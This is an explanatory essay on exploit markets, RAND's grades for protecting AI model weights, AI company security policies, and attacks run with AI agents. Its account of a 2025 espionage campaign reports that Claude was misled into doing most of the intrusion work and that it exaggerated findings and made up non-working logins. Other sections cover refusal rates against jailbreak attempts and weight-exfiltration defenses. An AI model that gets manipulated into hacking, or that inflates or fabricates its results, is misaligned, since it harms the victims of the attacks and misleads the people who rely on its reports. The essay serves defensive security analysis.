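Google's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a second set of iPhone exploits besides Coruna, called DarkSword, which several surveillance companies and suspected state hackers had used in separate campaigns since at least November 2025, against targets in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere. DarkSword used several zero-days.

Even Russia's SVR seems to use exploits from this market. Between November 2023 and July 2024, hackers attacked visitors to Mongolian government websites. Lecigne (2024), in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, reported that Google suspected APT29, the SVR group that broke into Microsoft. The hackers used the same exploits as NSO and Intellexa, another spyware company, and fixes for the flaws were already available. The SVR can presumably develop its own exploits,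 but agencies prefer cheap methods when those are good enough.

In November 2026 the security company Sekoia described a larger campaign of the same sort, which it attributes to APT29 with moderate to high confidence. The attackers had tampered with or copied prominent websites in the United States, Ukraine, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria. For one week they also controlled a Ukrainian visitor-tracking service. Thousands of sites load its code, and the attack exposed visitors to hundreds of them. The affected websites included those of an energy company and European political parties. Sekoia thinks the attackers may have got the exploits from someone else.

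Sekoia says the makers had fixed every flaw before the campaign began, and fully updated phones were safe. Old phones may be an exception. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* checked three of Apple's security notices for iOS 16.7, an older version of iPhone software, and found no mention of one of the two flaws that the attackers used against it. Apple had fixed the other, which may have been enough to stop the attack. But people whose phones can't run newer software depend on the maker to keep fixing the old version, and they can't make up for missing fixes by being careful.

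The trade between these parties is hard to follow because much of it passes through intermediaries. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes brokers and resellers as essential to the supply of hacking tools, and their secrecy as a gap in current policy. A company that vets its customers may not know who the final customer is.

### The executive who sold to a Russian broker

An insider stole at least one set of hacking tools from a Western company. Peter Williams, an Australian, was the general manager of Trenchant, the hacking-tools division of the American defense contractor L3Harris. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty in a US court to stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice, he had taken at least eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker that advertised itself as a reseller to customers including the Russian government.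 His employer had meant to sell them only to the United States and selected allies. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker, Operation Zero, and said the broker had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorized user.

Those facts are established, but a connection with Coruna is not. In March 2026, TechCrunch reported that two former L3Harris employees had said Trenchant developed at least part of Coruna. If they are right, Williams's sales would be a simple explanation for how a suspected Russian espionage group got it. The dates fit, and so do the English notes in the code, though many other companies employ native English speakers. But Google has not named Coruna's maker, and no public court record shows that any of the eight components was part of Coruna. The sales also would not explain how the tools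 reached the thieves in China. The Russian group or the broker could have resold them, or someone could have copied them from a website that was using them, as Google's researchers did.

The Department of Justice put the contractor's loss at $35 million, or about $4.4 million for each component. Although this is a loss rather than a sale price, and a component is only part of a chain, the figure suggests that $5 million for a chain is not too high. It also shows a problem with Green's strategy, because making phones harder to hack raises the value of the exploits that still work, which increases the reward for an employee who steals them. Williams's job gave him access to his employer's exploits, so he did not need to find a flaw in an iPhone himself.

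## Guarding AI model weights: five grades of attacker instead of two

An AI company's most valuable property is its model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. They are stored as files, like the exploits Peter Williams stole from his employer, and anyone who copies them has the model. Hobbyists, criminal gangs, rival companies and intelligence agencies may all want them, so the company has to decide which of these attackers to try to stop. RAND has proposed five grades of attacker for that decision. Some AI companies now use RAND's terms, but they have often made firm promises only about attackers other than intelligence agencies, which is roughly where Mickens drew the line.

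### What a thief gets

Training is the expensive part of making a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. A thief avoids that cost. Running a stolen model takes computing power, which RAND priced at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

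The company that trained a model can make it refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close a customer's account. It has none of these controls over someone running a private copy, and it can't get the copy back. RAND counts one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Apple had already fixed the flaws behind Coruna's iPhone exploits when the exploits reached ordinary thieves, but nobody can send a fix to a stolen model.

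The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, which helps the defender because copying them takes time and may set off an alarm. Most employees also don't need to read the whole file, and can work with the model through software that doesn't let them copy the weights.

### Five grades of operation

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and fourteen senior employees of leading AI companies. The researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, each supported by a real case or by several experts. They then worked with the experts to estimate how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each vector.

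RAND grades operations rather than the organizations behind them. It calls the grades operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for each. The people, time and money in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Grade | Typical operation | People and time | Budget | Matching defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, or better hackers attacking at random | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
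| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 people with varied skills, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | SL5 |

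The definition of the highest security level, SL5, is more tentative than those of the other four. According to the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, or most of them, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations it is meant to stop.

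SL1 is roughly basic company security, plus limits on who can open sensitive files. RAND considers it insufficient against "all but the most trivial attackers". SL2 adds hardware security keys and outside reviews, and keeps the weights on servers instead of employees' own machines. SL3 also protects against the company's own staff. People reach the weights only through restricted software, the most sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and an intruder must get through two independent layers of security. SL4 isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it.

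RAND describes the grades as "thresholds along a continuum of capabilities", and the largest differences in budget lie inside Mickens's two tiers, not between them. The budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4, the step from criminals to states. It grows a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, between a lone professional and a syndicate, and again from OC4 to OC5, between a state's routine work and its highest priorities. The line between criminals and states is still real, because states have some things that money can't easily buy, such as legal cover and the power to tap communications networks.

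The grades apply to operations, so the same agency can belong in OC4 or OC5 depending on the operation. The SVR's intrusion into Microsoft looks like routine work, while the Mossad's pager operation looks like a top priority. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. At full budget, one OC5 operation costs as much as 100 OC4 operations. The grade a company faces therefore depends on how badly an agency wants its model, as well as on which agency it is.

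A leading model is probably valuable enough to attract an OC4 operation. If GPT-4's weights were worth only what they cost to train, a $10 million operation to steal them would have broken even with a 13% chance of success. A $1 billion operation would have cost more than the weights were worth, though it might make sense for a model that could do the work of a whole research staff.

A weakness of a single scale is that attackers differ in more than strength. OC3 includes both a syndicate with a million dollars and a disgruntled researcher with no budget who already has access to the weights. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, but it admits that the defenses overlap only partly. A company could spend heavily to keep syndicates out, and the researcher could still steal its model.

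Other schemes put the boundaries elsewhere. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set out six tiers in its 2013 report *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*. Attackers in the bottom two tiers use flaws that are already public, those in the middle two find new ones, and those in the top two create flaws, for example by tampering with a product before the victim buys it. The pager operation belongs near the top by that standard. The fourth tier contains both criminals and states, so the scheme has no boundary between the two, which is the one that matters most to the two-tier rule. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019), a paper about the spread of hacking tools through what it calls a "grand cyber arms bazaar", has only three categories, and its middle one also mixes states with criminal organizations. Both schemes grade the attacker, so unlike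 RAND's, they don't separate an agency's routine work from its priorities.

### Three routes to the weights

RAND scores each vector from 1 to 5, and each score stands for a range of probabilities. The table gives those ranges for three vectors that follow different patterns.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software that nobody has updated | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
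| Bribing or recruiting an employee | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Evading physical access controls | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |

Feasibility rises gradually for out-of-date software, where even an amateur has about an even chance. For bribery, it jumps at OC3, the level of a syndicate with money and criminal contacts, and a state's routine operation does no better. Only the third route, getting past physical access controls, fits the two-tier rule. Criminals rarely succeed at it, a routine state operation succeeds about half the time, and a top-priority one usually succeeds. By the scores in the table, nine of the 38 vectors are similarly out of reach below OC4, although the number given in RAND's text is eight.

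Averaging the scores of all 38 vectors gives 1.3 for OC1, 1.6 for OC2, 2.7 for OC3, 3.4 for OC4 and 4.2 for OC5. The largest step is again from lone hackers (OC2) to syndicates (OC3). This average is crude because it gives a military takeover of the building the same weight as a guessed password. It may also exaggerate that step, since each OC3 score reflects whichever member of the group is best at that attack. An insider may be best at one vector and a syndicate at another, but no single attacker has both sets of advantages.

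The scores are expert judgment. RAND describes them as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, which is unsurprising because most state operations stay secret. RAND thinks this secrecy makes the scores more likely to be too low than too high.

The scores are also based on a victim with only SL1 security, except where the attack targets a particular defense. They therefore show what states can do to an average technology company, but give little indication of how much a better-defended one could prevent. A success in the table is also only one step toward the weights. If a theft takes three steps in a row and each works 80% of the time, the whole operation works about half the time (0.8³). But an attacker with three independent routes to the same step, each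 with a 50% chance of working, will complete that step 88% of the time. Defenders therefore benefit from adding steps and closing routes, which is why the higher security levels limit how many people, programs and machines can access the weights.

### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was unusually explicit about which attackers it expected to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used graded sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 security standard covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programs that attack widely without specific targets. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, as well as a small number of other groups with similar resources. This threat profile is close to the British government's for OFFICIAL information, and even closer to Mickens's.

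Version 2.2 also narrowed the standard. Before May 14, 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. According to the version history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and left covered only those without access to the systems that process the weights. The standard would not have covered Williams, who had access to what he stole. ASL-3 therefore required less protection against insiders than RAND's similarly named SL3, which is supposed to stop them. Anthropic put the standard into effect for its new model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains.

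Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most over states:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
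| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical development work, with AI checking them | About SL4, so that not even teams backed by top-tier states can use a stolen model for catastrophic harm |

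Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company stopped to meet them while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay its own work as needed if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead on a highly capable model. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, a news account of the change, notes that the earlier policy had already acknowledged that one company might not be able to defend against state-level attacks. That policy had counted on governments to step in as AI improved.

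Anthropic has instead published goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The roadmap reports that in April 2026 the company chose and began two "moonshot" security projects, intended for a time when the world's best-resourced attackers may target it. Anthropic also aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of smaller improvements by July 1, 2027, because it reasons that security depends on the weakest link.

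Other companies hedge similarly. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends about SL2 for a model that could seriously help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and about SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. It adds that one company's security is worth much less if the rest of the field doesn't match it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lists security measures without tying them to RAND's grades. OpenAI says it would halt development of the most dangerous category of model until it had specified good enough safeguards.

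Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each signatory must set a "security goal" that names the attackers its measures are meant to stop. The goal must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, plus any other attackers the company expects. The code thus sets its minimum at the same boundary as the joke, and each company decides whether it expects attacks by states.

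### Leaving out the likeliest thieves

A company that excludes states from its security promises is at least being honest. RAND's experts include people who have worked on both sides of state operations, and even they describe SL5 protection only as plausible. An AI company with a few years' security experience would be misleading its customers and regulators if it guaranteed its weights against Chinese or Russian intelligence. Excluding states publicly also lets outsiders see the gap in protection and argue about it, which they can't do if a company says only that it takes security seriously.

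Anthropic also excluded these groups under ASL-3 because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That expectation concerns L, the loss in the expected-loss formula. A state with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model whose main danger is that it could teach an amateur, so the loss is small even if the theft is likely. This is a sensible way to set priorities for such models.

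The argument depends on the model staying with the state that stole it. Coruna's exploits spread beyond the spies who used them, and weights could spread the same way, through a bribed official or a careless contractor. An amateur who could never have broken into the company might then get the model secondhand. A state has good reason to guard a model it paid to steal, but the makers of hacking tools had the same reason to guard their tools, and Coruna's exploits still got out.

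The argument also fails for models that can automate research. States would gain most from stealing these models, because they could use them to speed up their own AI programs and weapons research. Both the chance of an attack and the loss from a successful one are therefore higher. Anthropic accepts this in its recommendation, which calls for protection even against teams backed by top-tier states. But SL4 stops most routine state operations, and stealing such a model would surely be a top priority for some state. The policy suggests that states bound by a credible safety agreement would not have to count as threats, so diplomacy might lower p for attackers that security can't stop.

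Partial protection is also less useful for weights than for most things, because one theft is enough. If better security cuts a routine state operation's chance of success from 80% to 40%, the chance of theft over three attempts is still 78%, compared with 99% without the improvement. To keep the total risk below 10% over ten attempts, the company would have to hold each attempt's chance of success to about 1%. Delaying a theft still has some value, though. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. A spy delayed by a year may therefore get a model hardly better than the ones available at home.

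A company can leave an attacker out of its security promise and still make that attacker's work harder. Anthropic's planned ASL-3 measures included temporary access to the weights only with a colleague's approval, fake weights to lure intruders, and sweeps for hidden listening devices. These would inconvenience a spy at least as much as a criminal. The danger is that a company's managers read "out of scope" the way people read Mickens's joke, and stop paying for defenses against the attackers the promise excludes.

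It is doubtful that goals can prevent that without binding commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges the argument itself. He sees almost no meaningful commitments left about decisions to release models. That is a fair description of the text, but Anthropic has since gone further on security than the text required. In November 2026 it postponed the main training run for its next model until at least January, mainly to improve the protection of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay. He may extend it if progress is too slow, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

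Six weeks is a noticeable share of a lead over American rivals that is rarely more than a few months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company warns investors in its prospectus that such measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. The cost c(d) in the formula is therefore mostly lost time. The company bears that cost, but everyone else would bear much of the loss from a theft, so a company that weighed only its own losses would buy too little security.

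### Building for the top grade

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force, founded in March 2025, that is trying to make SL5 possible. Its contributors include Rob Joyce, the NSA's former hacking chief, and security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to work at that level now. Secure buildings and chips take years to make, so a company that waits until it needs them will be too late.

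The design resembles a government intelligence facility more than an office. The company's research network has no connection to the outside world. It contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the most sensitive models and run only software that the company has tested and approved. Links between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device does not by itself expose the data. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter sensitive areas unescorted, and even they may not work there alone.

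The most distinctive measure is a physical limit on the speed of the enclave's outgoing connection. Because the weights are so large, the limit makes copying them slow, and it holds even if every other defense fails. An intruder could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second, but would need about six months at one megabit per second, with a chance of discovery every day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a way to slow theft when a model has to send out answers, by checking that the answers are what the model would really produce and don't have pieces of the weights hidden in them. Both measures aim to stretch a secret theft from minutes or hours to days or years. A thief could shorten that time by compressing the weights, but would then get a somewhat worse model.

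The limit also burdens the company, because anything too large for the connection has to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They also acknowledge other problems. A company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, so it may need official help or new laws. Models learn from outside data, which may contain hidden attacks that nobody can yet detect reliably if the attacker is skilled. Current AI chips don't offer enough protection either. The protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the host computer, and the makers of commercial chips don't claim that their chips resist physical tampering.

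The draft therefore doesn't refute the assumption that nothing affordable stops an intelligence agency at full effort, because no one has built such a facility for AI and had a top-priority operation fail against it. But it does list specific problems that a defender would have to solve, some of which money and time could fix. It also shows that what counts as affordable depends on who is paying, since a company that spends billions on computing might build a weight enclave that a dentist's office never would.

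The timetable may be a bigger problem than the cost. The standard is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind name only SL4 for that situation. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and Amodei's remark that models might be one or two years from building their successors on their own. If the earlier date is right, the models will exist at least a year before the buildings meant to hold them.

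### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A weight enclave does little to protect the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. A rival that learned enough of these could train a comparable model without stealing any weights, if it had the computers and data.

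These insights are harder to guard because they are small and scattered. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a few lines or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass one on. The bandwidth limit that makes copying two terabytes take six months would let ten kilobytes through in less than a tenth of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack vectors and define five security levels for insights, matching the same five grades of attacker.

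Their main remedy is compartmentalization, in which each person learns only what their work requires. If 500 employees know a technique and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 39%, compared with 2% if only 20 know it. But researchers often make progress by hearing about each other's work, so a company that divides its staff this finely may make fewer valuable discoveries.

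The two lowest levels mostly require ordinary good practice, which, according to the report, leading developers "might already be implementing". The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication, some of which would need government support and years of preparation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organization to decide which insights justify these measures. Even at the highest level, a researcher who joins a competitor will still remember what worked.

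## Attackers equipped with AI agents

RAND grades operations largely by the people, time and money behind them. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do much of the skilled work. That threatens the two-tier rule's assumption that attackers stay in their tier. Coruna's exploits had reached ordinary thieves without AI, but by then a phone update could block the exploits.

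AI could let attackers carry out more of the kinds of attacks they already make. That would raise p in the expected-loss formula but leave basic care as effective as before. It could also give ordinary criminals rare skills, such as finding zero-days, which would lower r. Or it could make studying a victim closely take so little work that attackers could do it to everyone, and most people would lose the protection they get from being unimportant.

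### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its Claude models to break into organizations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

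People chose the targets, misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and approved the main steps. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent 2 to 6 hours taking and sorting the contents of a database, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. The agency in the earlier example could then reach 50 to 100 of its 2,000 targets a year instead of ten. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as logins that did not work, so the hackers had to check everything.

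The group was already well funded and worked for a state, so this was not a case of an ordinary attacker moving up a tier. Like Russia's SVR at Microsoft, it economized, relying mostly on free security-testing tools that anyone can download. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups could now potentially run similar attacks, which was a reasonable prediction, but the campaign doesn't confirm it.

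The report names no victims and omits the technical traces that defenders normally share so that others can check their own networks. Outside researchers complained about this, and some told Ars Technica that they doubted Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic said. Anthropic also sells Claude and ends its report by recommending AI for defense. Its records should be good evidence of what Claude did, since every request passed through its systems, but they are weaker evidence of who was behind the campaign and what happened on the victims' networks.

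Most of the misuse Anthropic has caught was less ambitious. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of 832 misused accounts had used AI to write malware, and only 6.5% had used it to help an intruder move through a network. But Anthropic can see only how its own models are used, and the most capable attackers may avoid those models to keep from being seen.

### The autumn of 2026

A year later, many more attackers were using AI agents. On November 24, 2026, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined free programs meant for testing an organization's defenses with either cheap open models, whose weights anyone can download, or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost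 little to run.

The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents make so much noise on a network that they are easy to detect, though later versions may be quieter. These findings strongly support the first half of the two-tier rule because they come from an agency that was trying to alarm its readers.

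The numbers elsewhere are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, which is more than a sevenfold increase in the daily rate. Many of these breaches may have involved AI, but the count doesn't show how many, and a single breach at a shared supplier can lead many customers to file reports.

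In November, the FBI issued an alert about Artex, one of the free testing programs. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the alert, which describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. After another attack on customers of a cloud backup service, intruders tried to sign in to more than 2,250 other organizations' systems. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. Artex's developer withdrew it in October, but copies were still circulating.

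The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning dated December 5, describes a broader shift toward "largely automated cyberattacks". (A presidential order tells US agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Since at least October, attackers had targeted critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI did not name the attackers or their victims. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks, but did not say how many.

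The rise is so recent that official statements have lagged behind it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of November 3, experts had not yet seen an increase in exploited flaws to match the surge in discovered ones. Three weeks later, the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. Victims often report late, which may explain the difference. The two statements also measure different things, since an intruder who finds a forgotten password doesn't exploit a software flaw.

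The FBI says that Artex lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once. The NCSC says such tools give a typical attacker no new abilities. Both can be right, because a typical attacker may already have the skills that the tools give a beginner. In RAND's terms, the tools may raise an amateur to roughly the level of a lone professional hacker. They also make it harder to tell who is attacking. The FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, so a victim who finds traces of it still doesn't know which tier the intruder belongs to.

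### Less room for mistakes

An attacker's ability to search thoroughly matters most to defenders who get nearly everything right. Suppose a company has 20 forgotten weaknesses, such as old accounts without a second login factor, and an intruder has a 2% chance of having time to check each one. The intruder will find at least one 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). If an AI agent raises that chance to 20%, the intruder will find at least one of the same weaknesses 99% of the time. The company could have fixed them all easily, but it can no longer rely on intruders overlooking them.

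The NCSC's advice has become more demanding as a result. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency now wants organizations to update internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". In Verizon's data, the median organization took 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting. So when the NCSC calls the attacks preventable, it means that good practice stops them, whether or not most organizations follow it. A person with an automatically updated phone is much closer to good practice than a company with thousands of old systems.

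### A test network built to resist

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months working with the security company SpecterOps to build a harder network, called Zero Energy. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many recommended practices. Unlike earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weak path for the models to find.

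AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed. The times and costs below are from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
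| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve the test until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

RAND's lowest grade of operation covers one person with limited expertise, several days and $1,000. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run fits within that time, and the budget would pay for almost six runs. A grade based on people, time and money can therefore badly underestimate an attacker who has such a model without its safeguards.

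The test was easier than a real attack in some important ways. No security team was watching, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though it didn't give them any logins. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and all the runs were against the same network. AISI still regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models did original security research that it hadn't seen in its earlier tests.

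The NCSC cautions that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But it thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could get into the networks of some British companies, especially companies that fall short of its baseline standards. It expects such attacks would probably be detectable. Detectability helps a company with people on duty at night, but not a small firm that checks its logs once a month.

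### Who has the rare skills

Finding zero-days used to require rare experts, but the newest models can now do it. In an OpenAI test containing 20 serious known flaws, GPT-6 Astra also found two unknown ones and used them in an exploit chain, according to Fortune (2026). *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, describes several more zero-days that Astra found in widely used software and mobile devices. GPT-5.6 Sol had missed them, and Astra's successful runs also cost substantially less than Sol's.

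There is little public evidence that ordinary criminals are using this ability. If they were, the NCSC should have seen some zero-days among the attacks it examined in November, though these are harder to spot than old flaws. One likely reason is that developers restrict access. AISI and the NCSC were discussing models with their safeguards off, while public versions refuse many requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around these limits, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

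At a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who made eight independent attempts would have a 51% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915⁸). But later attempts should be harder, because OpenAI watches high-risk accounts more closely and refuses them more kinds of request. An attacker also needs many useful answers in a row to complete an intrusion. An operation that needed ten separate disallowed answers, with only one chance at each, would almost never succeed.

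These restrictions may delay attackers only briefly. AISI's work suggests that open models are four to six months behind the best ones, and the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. No company can enforce restrictions on someone who runs an open model privately, as is also true of a stolen one. Mishcon de Reya expects the most advanced AI operations to stay with capable states, which can afford to build specialized systems. That would preserve a gap between the tiers, but defenders would still face criminals who can do what only states could do a few years earlier.

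### When attention becomes cheap

An attacker who pays k for an attempt and succeeds with probability s profits only from targets worth more than k/s. If a skilled person costs $3,000 for a week's work and succeeds one time in ten, only targets worth more than $30,000 justify the effort. If an AI agent can do the same work for $200, the threshold falls to $2,000, and many small businesses and private people become worth attacking individually.

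Defenses that work because attackers give up will lose much of their value against attackers with AI agents. The hackers for hire in the Google study charged more when an account had a second factor, partly because breaking in took more effort. Help desks, already vulnerable to persistent callers, would do worse against an agent that can make hundreds of different attempts. A security key, by contrast, works equally well no matter how many fake pages its owner visits.

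So far the evidence for this change is mostly about organizations. The database example from 2025 shows how little human time an operation can need, and the 2026 attacks show criminals pursuing many organizations at once. Neither the NCSC nor the FBI has published figures showing that private individuals now face the persistent, tailored attacks that one Google user in a million used to face. It is better documented that attackers are making more attempts of a familiar kind. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly describes a gain in speed, scale and efficiency that is unlikely to change what attackers want.

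### Faster repairs

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In his speech on November 3, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Horne credited AI with making it possible to find and fix flaws faster than ever.

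A fix protects people only after they install it, and until then it can help attackers find the flaw. Releasing a thousand fixes a month helps someone whose phone updates overnight, but a hospital that has to test every update on old equipment may just end up with a longer list of known weaknesses.

Defenders also can't give AI as much freedom as attackers can. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC official Dave Chismon argues that this imbalance will probably let AI-assisted attacks grow for now. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attack problems are technical and defense problems are political. An attacker whose agent fails nine times in ten can still profit from the tenth attempt. But a defensive agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day about which accounts and machines to block, and gets 99% of them right, will make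 ten mistakes a day, one of which could shut down the payroll.

### Software with a proof

Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws, whereas fixing them one by one never shows that none are left. Someone states precisely what a program must never do, such as read memory outside its own area, and then proves that no permitted input can make the program do it. A separate program checks every step of the proof.

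Testing can't give that assurance, because there are too many inputs. Two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and a computer that tried a million of them a second would need about 585,000 years. A proof covers every combination, but writing one used to take years of expert work. The verification of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. The work suits AI because a program checks each step of a proof and rejects any that are wrong, whereas the Chinese hackers had to check Claude's exaggerated findings themselves.

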